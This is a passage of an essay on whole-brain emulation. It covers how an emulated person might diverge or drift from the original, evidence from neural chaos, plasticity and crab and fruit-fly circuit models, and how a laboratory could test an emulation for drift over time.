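People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt pain, and their injuries accumulate over the years. In 1950 the psychologist Gordon McMurray described a Canadian student, known as Miss C, who had bitten off the tip of her tongue as a child and burned herself badly by kneeling on a hot radiator. Discomfort makes other people shift their weight when they stand for a long time and turn over in their sleep, but she did neither. This damaged her joints, and she died of infections at 29.

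In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues studied six children with the condition, from three families in northern Pakistan. All had injured their lips or tongues by biting them, and most had suffered fractures or bone infections. The children could feel touch, warmth and pressure. The researchers traced the condition to mutations in SCN9A, the gene for a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves need to signal.

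Their injuries show how much people depend on the pain system, but not what the feeling itself contributes. The children's nerves failed to send the signal, so both the processing and the feeling were missing. Miss C also lacked more than the feeling, since her heart rate, blood pressure and breathing didn't change when McMurray gave her strong electric shocks and put her limbs in very hot water. By contrast, if the laboratory modelled the pain nerves in the woman's emulation correctly, the signals would arrive and affect the rest of the model, whether or not it felt anything.

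Pain asymbolia is a closer comparison. People with this condition notice an injury and can say where it is, but they don't mind it and may do nothing to protect themselves. Moncoucy and colleagues argue that the distress they lack is what normally makes people look after their bodies. But the condition typically comes from brain damage between the cingulate gyrus and the insular cortex, which affects how the brain processes emotion. That damage could remove both the distress and the protective behaviour without the loss of one causing the loss of the other.

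### The argument from speed

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Parra give a different reason why a substitute might fall short. They think experience belongs to physical fields, such as the brain's electromagnetic field, and that these fields process information faster than a digital computer could. In *Costs of embodiment* (2024), Gómez-Emilsson argues that computer scientists usually count the steps in a calculation but neglect the time and energy needed to move information around a physical machine.

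His example is a flat computer with n parts arranged in a circle, in which a straight wire joins every pair. The number of wires and the largest possible number of crossings are

wires = n(n − 1)/2

crossings = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24

With six parts there are 15 wires and 15 crossings. With 100 parts there are 4,950 wires and about 3.9 million crossings. If signals have to take turns wherever wires cross, the delays soon take longer than the calculation. Real chips avoid much of this by stacking wires in layers and sending many signals along shared routes. But the example still shows that a machine can be slow even when the number of steps looks manageable.

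Parra asks readers to imagine a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians correctly but takes seconds instead of milliseconds. The car gives the right output too late to be useful. He thinks timing matters in the same way throughout the brain.

One reply is that an emulation doesn't have to keep up with the outside world if its world is simulated too. If the woman's emulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, like the Fudan model, the laboratory would wait a minute, instead of half a second, for it to swear after touching a simulated pan. But the pan, the hand and every model neuron would slow down by the same factor, so events inside the simulation would keep their order and relative timing, and the emulation couldn't tell from inside that it was slow.

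This reply fails when the emulation has to interact with something that doesn't slow down to match it. If the emulation controlled a robot body and knocked a cup off a table, the cup would hit the floor in about 0.4 seconds. By then, the emulation would have run through only about 0.003 seconds of its own time. Gómez-Emilsson gives the similar case of a robot that collides with things because it processes images too slowly. A slow chip would also fail among living neurons, which would continue at their usual speed. Even in a simulated world, timing would go wrong if the engineers let one process lag behind the others.

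Parra answers the reply by arguing that fields interact so quickly and intricately that simulating even some simple systems in enough detail would take longer than the age of the universe. That would be a serious problem if the emulation had to follow every field at the finest scale, but he doesn't show that it does. An electromagnetic change crosses a human head in a few billionths of a second at most, while neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire, so a model can usually treat the field as changing instantly and recalculate it at each step.

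Even when speed matters, we can't use it to tell whether experience is missing, because a slow emulation with a rich inner life would also drop the cup.

### Where a difference might show first

The accounts lead to different expectations about an emulation without experience. The first three rows of the table are for a model in which nothing else does what experience did in the woman.

| Account | Where the emulation would probably differ first | What would probably survive |
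|---|---|---|
| Experience gives activities their value | Things people do for the feeling, such as listening to music, playing or exploring, and choices between very different pleasures | Reflexes |
| Experience helps people to use information flexibly | Learning which new action pays off, and adjusting when the rules change | Reflexes and perhaps old habits |
| Experience is a fast computation in a field | Quick reactions to complicated scenes in a physical body, such as crossing a busy road | The same tasks in a slowed simulated world, if the model can calculate what the field does |
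| Experience has no function | Nowhere, because of missing experience | All behaviour that the physical model gets right |

To find out which row is correct, researchers would have to change someone's experience without changing anything else that affects behaviour. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham came closer to this than most in 2006, using two versions of a masking task. Volunteers identified shapes equally well in both versions but reported seeing them more often in one. This removed the difference in accuracy that complicates research on blindsight and masked learning. But brain scans showed more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex in the version with more reports of seeing.

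Some difference of this kind is unavoidable, because people report what they see by speaking or pressing buttons, and neurons control both.

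## Why might a missing process show up only later?

The woman's emulation could talk to her sister all afternoon without making a mistake and still be behaving strangely by spring. A running copy can diverge from the original in two ways. In trajectory divergence, its moment-by-moment activity departs from what the original's would have been. Drift is a lasting change in its typical behaviour that is larger than the normal variation in the original's behaviour.

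Weather models can both diverge and drift. If a forecaster gets today's air pressure slightly wrong, the model will diverge from the real weather, and its forecast for a particular day next month will be worthless, but it will still produce cold winters and warm summers. If the model leaves out sea ice, tomorrow's forecast may be excellent, but the model will drift, and its winters will come out too mild decade after decade.

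### Errors that grow within seconds

In a chaotic system, a small difference between two nearly identical states grows roughly exponentially:

d(t) = d(0) · e^(kt)

Here d(0) is the difference at the start, t is the time since then, and k is the rate of growth. Let a difference of 1 mean that the two systems are as unlike as one brain at two unrelated moments. Suppose the emulation starts with an error of one millionth, and errors grow at a rate of 10 per second. The difference reaches 1 after

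t = ln(1,000,000) / 10 ≈ 1.4 seconds

Better scanning barely delays the divergence between the emulation and the brain. Halving the initial error delays it by ln(2)/10, or about 0.07 seconds, and making the error a thousand times smaller delays it by only 0.7 seconds. To keep the emulation matched to the brain for a minute, the laboratory would have to reduce the initial error to around 10⁻²⁶¹, which no instrument could do.

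The growth rate here is an assumption, but small disturbances do seem to spread quickly in the cortex. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 extra spikes at the next step and almost 22,000 at the one after. In a healthy brain, inhibitory neurons keep the total from growing like this, but different cells end up firing at different times.

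London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, regardless of what the rat is sensing. That is several times the effect of the electric fields that Anastassiou and colleagues measured, so at any moment noise could easily hide the effect of leaving those fields out of a model.

A small change to a brain model can have large effects that appear only later. In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) simulated a million neurons with almost half a billion synapses, taking the long-range wiring from scans of human brains and the local wiring from cats. They ran the model twice from the same state, without noise, and added a single spike to one neuron in one of the runs. The two runs looked alike at first, but within half a second the activity of the whole model cortex was different.

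Removing a spike had the same effect, and the neuron's type and location made no significant difference. On average, the runs took 400 milliseconds to differ by one standard deviation. Larger networks diverged faster, although Izhikevich and Edelman didn't examine this in detail. A smaller disturbance, a single extra input to one cell, took longer to spread and often had no effect.

### A brain would not match itself either

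A real brain would fail the same test, so failing it need not be fatal for emulation. If someone could return the woman's brain to exactly the state it was in at noon yesterday and let the afternoon begin again, the afternoon would go differently, because brains contain randomness. For example, a spike that reaches a synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter, and whether it succeeds depends on the jostling of a few molecules.

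In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) saved the complete state of a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons. They then restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers that determined events such as failures at synapses. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs. The difference grew at a changing rate during this time, so the exponential formula is a simplification.

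The researchers then made all the random events identical in both runs and shifted most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond. The runs diverged more slowly than before, but their voltages ended up differing by a similar amount. Chaos therefore turns even a tiny error into a complete mismatch, though ordinary synaptic noise does so faster.

An emulation whose spikes diverge from the woman's within a second hasn't failed, because her own brain would also diverge if it ran again from the same state. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard requires only that errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A fair test compares the emulation with the range of things the woman might have done.

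That range can be narrow even when the spikes are unpredictable. When Nolte and colleagues fed their model the same recorded touch signals in several runs, its overall response looked almost identical each time. A few neurons fired at nearly the same moments in every run, although the fibres carrying the signals made up at most 7% of the connections to neurons in any layer examined. The surrounding circuit helped by spreading and strengthening the signal.

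Real neurons can be similarly precise. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief bursts just after a touch, and the number of spikes often varied as little as is mathematically possible. This limits how far we can generalise from London and colleagues, who concluded that the cortex mostly has to rely on how often neurons fire rather than exactly when.

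If the sister asks what the family dog was called, the emulation and the woman should give the same answer, because the question and the memory largely determine it. If the sister asks what to have for supper, and the woman liked fish and pasta equally, a few neural spikes could decide the answer, so the two could answer differently.

Izhikevich and Edelman considered whether their result meant that individual spikes are so volatile that only the statistics of firing matter, or that every spike helps determine exactly what an animal does at a given moment. The second interpretation fits experiments in which rats responded to the stimulation of a single neuron. Both can be true of an emulation, since the woman's fondness for fish depends on the statistics of firing, while what she eats tonight may depend on a single spike.

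Small choices can also have large consequences. One copy of the woman might accept a invitation that another declines, make a close friend as a result, and move to another town. Ten years later the two copies could have different jobs and opinions, even if the laboratory had omitted nothing. To say that one of them had drifted, we would have to show that it had become someone the woman was unlikely to become in its circumstances.

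### Processes that take days

Noise hides a small error only while the error has no preferred direction. A missing process may push in the same direction every day.

A missing process may also have no detectable effect at first. A scan captures the brain's state, but an emulation also needs the rules for how that state changes. Every synapse in the model could have exactly the right strength on the first morning even if the rule for strengthening and weakening synapses was slightly wrong, so examining the synapses that morning would not reveal the mistake.

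Suppose the faulty rule makes a group of synapses 1% stronger each day than they should be, and nothing corrects it. After n days, the error is

error = 1.01ⁿ − 1

The error passes 20% after about 18 days. If the emulation also has a corrective process that removes a tenth of the previous day's error every day, the error from the same fault levels off at about 11%.

| Day | Error without correction | Error with correction |
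|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| 18 | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| 30 | 34.8% | 10.5% |
| 70 | 100.7% | 11.1% |

These numbers are invented, and a real error might grow steadily, stop growing by itself, or have no effect until it passed a threshold. But the example shows why it matters whether the process the laboratory left out corrected errors.

Neurons have slow processes, known as homeostatic plasticity, that counteract changes in their activity. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano, Sacha Nelson and colleagues silenced rat neurons in a dish for two days, and the neurons' synapses became stronger. When the researchers instead blocked inhibition, the neurons fired much more at first, but over the next two days their synapses weakened and their firing returned almost to normal. A recording of a few minutes would have shown the increase in firing but not the later changes.

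Living circuits may depend on similar adjustments throughout life. *Animal to animal variability in motor pattern production* (2005) compared the neurons that drive part of the stomach in young and adult lobsters. The adult neurons were larger but fired in very similar patterns, which suggests that something regulated the circuit as it grew. An emulation without such regulation might work well until learning or a fault like the one in the table pushed its activity too high or too low.

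Memory loss is a clear human example of a failure that shows up only later. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and recall much of his childhood, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of events. Someone who chatted with him for five minutes might have noticed little, but if they left the room and came back later, they would have had to introduce themselves again.

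The brain also stabilises new memories over hours, days and sometimes years, a process called consolidation. An emulation could have a working hippocampus but fail to consolidate memories properly. The woman's sister might visit one Monday in March, find on Tuesday that the emulation remembers the visit perfectly, and discover in June that it has forgotten the whole month. In the sea slug experiments, only the long-lasting change needed new proteins, which suggests that an emulation that left out protein production could form memories but fail to keep them.

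Adult brains also form new connections and remove old ones, especially after an injury, and these changes can be slower still. *A Simple Rule for Dendritic Spine and Axonal Bouton Formation* presents a model of how the visual cortex reorganises after damage to part of the retina, in which 400 neurons can grow and lose the small structures that form synapses. A model with fixed wiring might respond correctly on the day of the injury but never recover the way a living brain would.

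A participant in an online discussion described a case in which surgeons replace each of a person's neurons with a chip that does what the neuron does now but can't grow new synaptic connections. The participant thought the person would be conscious but would run into problems in the long term. If that is right, behaviour can go wrong late even though experience was there from the start.

If the chips never changed, the emulation's tastes and habits would stay as they were at the scan. The woman's would change over ten years, so the difference between them would grow even if the chips had not drifted in the strict sense.

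Slow processes can also affect whether a network keeps working at all. When Izhikevich and Edelman started their model with a few random spikes, its activity soon died out. They then supplied it with random synaptic signals for 30 minutes of simulated time and let the synapses adjust. When they switched the random signals off, the activity continued by itself because plasticity had changed the connections between the model neurons.

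However, the laboratory can safely leave out some slow processes. Living cells constantly replace their ion channels and must keep making the right number of each kind. The emulation stores these quantities as numbers, which don't wear out, so a process that only repairs living tissue may be unnecessary. But some repair processes may also change what the brain does, and the laboratory has to worry about those.

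### Differences that ordinary conditions hide

An error can be present from the start, without growing, and have no visible effect until something unusual happens. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, and her colleagues have studied this possibility in a circuit in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, the same kind that Szücs and colleagues connected to their electronic neuron. Three groups of neurons in the circuit fire repeatedly in a fixed order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm.

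Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the circuit's parts must be set to produce this rhythm. They built model circuits from three neurons and seven synapses, with five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. They then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst of spikes, and compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters.

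In 452,516 of the model circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the range found in the real animals. Some of these circuits had nearly identical rhythms even though their synapses differed in strength by a factor of three or more. Only one synapse clearly had to be weak. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a similar result with another type of model. Seven of that model's 15 parameters varied across almost their whole allowed range among circuits with the same firing order.

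This is encouraging for the woman's laboratory, because its emulation may behave normally even if some parameters are wrong. But it also means that normal behaviour is poor evidence that the parameters are right. A circuit has many more parameters than its output has features, so very different circuits can look the same until someone disturbs them. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls this hidden variation "cryptic".

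Temperature is one such disturbance. The crab *Cancer borealis* lives in water that can vary between 8 and 24°C in a day. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) isolated the neurons that set the pace of the crab's pyloric rhythm and warmed them from 7 to 31°C. At moderate temperatures, the neurons from different crabs kept a steady pattern as they sped up. Above 23°C, some continued to speed up, some slowed down, and many stopped.

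In *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) changed the acidity of the fluid around crab neurons. They tested the pyloric circuits of 15 crabs and 15 of the circuits that drive a crab's heart. Both kinds generally kept their rhythm between pH 6.1 and 8.8, although many ion channels work quite differently across that range. At pH 5.5, which is very acidic for a crab, six of the 15 heart circuits faltered.

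Haley and colleagues think the crabs almost certainly differed in how many ion channels of each type their neurons had, though they inferred this from earlier work and did not count the channels. The differences were not completely hidden, since neurons with a slower rhythm in normal conditions also tended to be slower in very acidic fluid. Careful measurement in ordinary conditions can therefore give some warning of how a circuit will behave in extreme ones.

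Computer models let researchers examine the hidden parts directly. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built 36 model circuits that had different parameters but all kept the pyloric rhythm from 10 to 25°C. When heated further, some went silent and others fired irregularly. Even below 25°C, the circuits produced the rhythm differently at different temperatures. A current that ended each burst at 10°C might do very little at 25°C, because another had gradually taken over.

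A model that omits something may therefore work at one temperature and fail at another. When Alonso and Marder removed one potassium current from one of their circuits, its rhythm broke down at 10°C but was almost normal at 25°C. When they removed a different potassium current from another circuit, it kept going at 10°C but went silent at 25°C. If the second circuit were an emulation and its builders tested it only at 10°C, they could conclude that the missing current was unnecessary.

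Two stresses together can reveal a weakness sooner than either does alone. In *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) warmed circuits from 29 crabs in normal, acidic or alkaline fluid. In cool conditions, the altered acidity made little difference to the rhythm. But at 23°C, some circuits in acidic or alkaline fluid were already failing, while all 15 in normal fluid kept a strong rhythm at every temperature below 25°C.

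The temperature at which an animal's rhythm fails may also change over time. According to Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, the animal's environment may influence it. Alonso and Marder note that animals usually take at least three or four weeks to acclimatise to heat, which is long enough for a neuron to replace many of its ion channels. An emulation without that slow adjustment could match a crab in April but fail in a July heatwave that the crab survived.

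A crab's stomach is very different from a human personality, and the woman's brain may have more ways to compensate for a fault. But her laboratory would probably test her emulation in a quiet room, with a healthy, well-rested virtual body. Its staff might not think to simulate a high fever or four nights without sleep. If the model has no variable for temperature, a fever can't make it delirious, even if the same fever would have made her delirious.

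### Different experience, similar behaviour

Another participant in an online discussion suggested how an emulation's experience might differ from the original's without anyone noticing for a long time. Emulators will have limited computing power, so they will leave out processes that don't seem to affect how rationally people think or what kinds of experience they report. Some of those processes might still affect what experience is like. The emulation would then give roughly the same reports as the original, and its behaviour would diverge "only statistically or over long term". The participant raised this for discussion and did not hold it strongly.

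No single occasion can reveal a statistical difference. If the woman laughed at 55 out of every 100 jokes her sister told and the emulation laughs at 52, each laugh and each silence is in character. To notice the difference, the sister would have to count the laughs, and she would need the next section's methods to work out how many jokes to tell.

The proposal doesn't require experience to do anything beyond physics. Its author accepted that experiences depend on computation and that the omitted processes affect behaviour through computable physical laws. A laboratory with more computing power could therefore add those processes, which should correct both the emulation's laughter and its experience. But if the emulation laughs less, that shows only that the laboratory missed something, not that the missing thing had any role in experience.

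### "Learning to Be Me"

Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) is about a copy that diverges from its original. Nearly everyone in the story has a small computer called a jewel in their skull, which receives the same sensory signals as the brain. A device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and adjusts the jewel whenever they differ. Once people are adults, surgeons give the jewel control of the body and remove the brain.

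While waiting for this operation, the narrator finds his body doing and saying things he did not intend. He eventually realises that he is the jewel. The teacher has stopped working, so his thoughts no longer match the brain's, and the brain still controls the body. The operation goes ahead, the brain is destroyed, and the jewel takes over.

While the teacher worked, the jewel would have matched the brain even if it had been a rather poor copy, because the teacher kept correcting it. Years of agreement were therefore weak evidence of what the jewel would do alone. The same would be true of the chips that Benitez and colleagues imagine training inside patients, if living tissue kept correcting the chips until the engineers removed them. The woman's laboratory can't correct its model this way, because she is dead.

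When the teacher fails, the jewel's trajectory diverges from the brain's, which can happen without drift. The two have the same memories and character but no longer think the same thoughts, just as two runs of Nolte and colleagues' model would diverge. At least as Egan tells it, the jewel still has experience, because it narrates the story and is terrified, so it would be wrong to conclude from the divergence that it feels nothing.

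### What would missing experience look like?

Suppose the woman's emulation has no experience. That absence produces none of these patterns if epiphenomenalism is true, or if something else in the emulation has the same effects as experience. So suppose also that experience did something in the woman's brain that nothing in the emulation does.

If leaving out a process removed even one spike, the emulation's activity would diverge from the original brain's almost at once. But a single failed synapse would have the same result, so we could learn nothing about experience from the divergence.

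We might also expect obvious mistakes on the first afternoon, because most of what people credit to experience happens quickly. The woman swore within a second or two of feeling the pan. If only the pain could have made her swear, an emulation without the pain would touch the virtual pan and say nothing. Yudkowsky predicted seizures, and he didn't suggest that they would take years to begin. Someone who thinks that missing experience would show only later has to explain the delay.

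Experience might have a very small effect at any moment that accumulates over time, like the 1% error in the synapses. Or it might matter only in new situations, as it would if it helps people use information flexibly. The emulation could then rely on the woman's old habits until something happened that they didn't cover, such as a death in the family or a move abroad.

The third explanation involves pleasure. Suppose that enjoying music was what kept the woman listening to it. Her synapses would have stored an expectation that music was worth the effort, and the scan would have copied that expectation. A common rule in models of learning updates such an expectation V after each experience:

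new V = V + a · (r − V)

where r is the reward received and a is the speed of learning. If V starts at 1, r is now always 0 because nothing feels good, and a is 0.05, then V falls below half after 14 evenings of music. The emulation would put on her favourite records in the first week as eagerly as she did, and by the second month it might not bother.

Animals behave like this when a reward stops. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food keeps pressing for a while after the food runs out. Its pressing declines gradually because it is still acting on what it learned earlier.

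A missing mechanism could cause every one of these failures too. If the laboratory forgot to make the model's dopamine neurons respond to music, r would also be 0, and the emulation would lose interest at the same rate. An emulation that enjoyed nothing and one with a faulty reward signal could therefore behave identically over the two months.

Some late failures are better evidence of a faulty mechanism than of missing experience. Turrigiano and colleagues saw synapses adjust in a dish of neurons, which few people think has experiences. Some memory consolidation happens during deep sleep, when people often have little or no experience to report. If the emulation cried out when it touched a hot pan, enjoyed its records and wept at a funeral, but had forgotten all of it six months later, we would do better to look for a fault in how it stores memories than to conclude that it had felt nothing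 at the time.

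## How could one measure whether an emulation drifts from its original?

If the woman's emulation forgets a whole month of visits, her sister will notice. A slow loss of interest in music is harder to identify as drift, because living people lose interest in things too. The laboratory would need to know how much the woman herself varied and how large a difference could arise by chance. Neuroscientists have already had to work out how to check a brain model against an animal, mostly with fruit flies, whose brains are small enough to map completely.

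### A model of the fly's brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain with leaky integrate-and-fire equations. Every neuron has the same threshold and resting voltage. The connectome supplies the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and software predicts from the microscope images whether a neuron excites or inhibits the others. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage, which they set to 0.275 millivolts.

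No neuron in the model fires until someone activates part of the network. When the researchers made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. This happened in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled connection strengths.

Shiu and colleagues also tested predictions on living flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four made the proboscis extend. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types of neuron don't move the proboscis, so someone who predicted "no effect" every time would have been right about 92 types, or 87%. Across all 164 predictions that they could check,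 91% agreed with experiments, and the figure falls to 84% without this set. A score for the woman's emulation could mislead in the same way if nearly everybody would answer most of the questions alike.

### "Upload"

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

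Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a program that converts contact with sugar or virtual dust into activity in sensory neurons, runs Shiu and colleagues' brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads a few output neurons and moves the virtual body for the same length of time. Two of the output neurons steer, another sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, determine the leg movements. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the body. The video also showed activity in a model of the visual system, but this activity had little influence on what the fly did.

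Neuroscientists objected that the video couldn't show whether the brain model was any good. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that a body with built-in walking can turn almost any signal into steps. In a simple arena with one task at a time, the fly may also have only one sensible thing to do next. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants to know whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, and whether an "upload" has an individual fly's memories. It regards an upload without them as a generic model.

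Eon had described most of these limitations itself and said its results did not prove that wiring alone was enough to reproduce a fly's full behaviour. Shiu conceded to a reporter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues released a virtual fly that walked with a simulation of a worm's nervous system instead of a fly's. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they connected a simulation of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* to the fly's body. The body sent sensory information to the worm's network, and a second network, the decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The researchers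 trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and repeats those that earn a reward.

The result, called a digital sphinx, walked realistically. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for using six of them. The decoder had learned to produce walking from whatever activity the worm's neurons supplied. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said that even 300 neurons produce enough varied activity for this to work.

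The sphinx shows that realistic movement is poor evidence for a brain model when another part of the system has been trained to move realistically. It is not an exact replica of Eon's system, which the company says relied on ready-made controllers and hand-chosen connections. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, thought a random network attached to the same body might also have produced a walking fly.

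The woman's laboratory could make the same mistake. To convert the activity of her model neurons into speech, the engineers might train a decoder on recordings of her voice and copies of her letters. This decoder could produce her favourite phrases from almost any brain activity. To check for this, the engineers could scramble the connections in a copy of the brain model, train a new decoder in the same way, and see whether her sister still recognises her.

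They should also stop training the decoder before a study of drift begins. If the decoder keeps learning to sound like the woman, it will mask changes in the brain model, much as the teacher in Egan's story kept adjusting the jewel to match the brain.

### Later flies

In September 2026, Janelia and Google released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't run the full loop from the senses to movement. The maker of one fly that played a rhythm game admitted that the fly had trained too heavily on a single track and couldn't play others, so testing it only on that track would have been misleading.

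A month later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran a much stricter test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). They modelled 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept Shiu and colleagues' parameters, and connected the network to a virtual body using two fixed rules and no trained decoder. They placed 20 simulated flies in nine arenas with a total of 32 odour sources behind walls.

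| Version of the fly | Share of the smell sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 18% |
| Measured wiring, with leg commands replayed and the senses off | 2% |

The flies therefore needed both the measured wiring and sensory feedback. *C. elegans* wiring paired with a capable decoder could not explain this result, because there was no decoder to do the learning.

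Yet the model's internal activity differed from a fly's. Outside the body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known functions, and only seven met the criteria the researchers had written down beforehand. In one failure, the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, couldn't activate the motor neuron for the jump until the researchers added an electrical synapse that the wiring map lacks. In the part of the brain that processes smells, a typical smell activated 68% of one class of neuron, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly.

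A steering neuron called DNa02 also seemed to work backwards. In a real fly, activating it on one side turns the fly towards that side. In the model, activating it increased activity in the leg motor neurons on that side, which turns the virtual fly away. A researcher who counted only how many smells the flies found would have missed the error.

### Testing the network and the person

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose testing a human emulation both as a network and as a person. For the network, they would measure how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, how strongly cells fire together, and how the whole network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose errors in the computing as well as in the biological model. For example, updating the neurons in time steps that are too long can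 make them fire in artificial synchrony, which gradually disappears as the steps get shorter.

To check whether the person has changed, Linssen and Koene suggest tests that psychologists already use. In the N-back test, someone watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well people adapt their strategy when the feedback changes. Other tests cover language, movement and social understanding, and the laboratory could add questions about the individual's memories and professional skills.

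The aim is for the emulation to match the original's scores, including the low ones. If the woman was dyslexic, her emulation should be dyslexic too. An emulation that could remember every telephone number it heard would have drifted from her as clearly as one that had become forgetful.

Linssen and Koene warn that passing even a comprehensive set of tests is "necessary, but not sufficient". Researchers don't agree on which tests an emulation needs or what scores would be good enough. They also generally can't read the meaning of a pattern of spikes, so it may be unclear what a network test measures. A more basic limit is that a person can meet far more situations than any set of tests could include.

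Becoming an emulation might also change someone. A woman who learned that she had died and now lived in a computer might grow withdrawn or take up religion even if every model synapse was perfect. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest giving the first tests directly after the upload, before her view of herself has had time to change. Those tests could find mistakes in the copying, but they couldn't detect drift. To detect it, the laboratory would have to repeat the tests for years and compare the results with the first ones, and by then a change in her view of herself could also explain any difference.

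### A study over time

The study would have to start while the woman was alive. She would answer a large set of questions, answer them again two weeks later, and repeat the exercise every year or so. The laboratory would then test the emulation on its first day, after a week, after a month, and at longer intervals for perhaps ten years. The scorers would not know whether an answer came from the woman or the emulation.

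Researchers should decide in advance what will count as drift. Minnick and colleagues' study shows why. They expected their model to fail one test, recorded that expectation, and then had to report that it had passed. The model missed the threshold on another test by 0.004 spikes a second, and they counted that as a failure.

Suppose the woman repeated her original answers 80% of the time when the laboratory asked her again after two weeks. An emulation that also gave her original answers 80% of the time would match her about as well as she matched herself, so it would be unfair to demand 100%.

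The laboratory also needs to know how often a stranger's results would match the woman's. If she and a stranger each get 80% of a quiz right, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results will agree 68% of the time. If the emulation's agreement with the woman fell from 80% to 70%, it would be hardly closer to her than the stranger was. Questions about her childhood would be more useful than general knowledge questions, because few strangers could answer them.

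How much her own answers vary depends on how much time has passed. If she agreed with herself 80% of the time after two weeks but only 60% of the time after ten years, an emulation that still gave 80% of her old answers ten years later might have changed too little. That could happen if its synapses never changed.

People who repeat a test may remember their answers, so researchers usually write new questions of the same kind. They could also save an emulation's state before the test and restore it afterwards, so that it wouldn't remember the questions. Running 100 copies from the same saved state, with different random numbers, would show how much its answers vary. But the copies would all share the same faults, so they couldn't show how reliable emulation is for people in general.

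Some tests should put the emulation in situations unlike any in the recordings used to fit it. It could learn a new card game, find its way around an unfamiliar city or deal with a dishonest friend. The laboratory would need records of how the woman handled similar situations to compare with the emulation's choices.

The researchers should also disturb the emulation in controlled ways, since the experiments on crabs showed that circuits can look alike until conditions change. They could vary one thing at a time, such as body temperature or hours of sleep, and record the effect and the recovery. Minnick and colleagues did something similar when they gave every neuron in their model a low level of random input without changing the wiring. Activating DNa02 then reduced the activity of the legs on its own side instead of increasing it, and sugar no longer had a clear effect on MN9.

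Disturbing an emulation is informative only if the model represents what the disturbance acts on. If engineers have to add a rule for how alcohol affects neurons, simulating a glass of wine mostly tests that rule.

### How many questions?

The number of questions depends on how small a change the laboratory wants to detect. To compare two rates of agreement, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent items needed in each group is roughly

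n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

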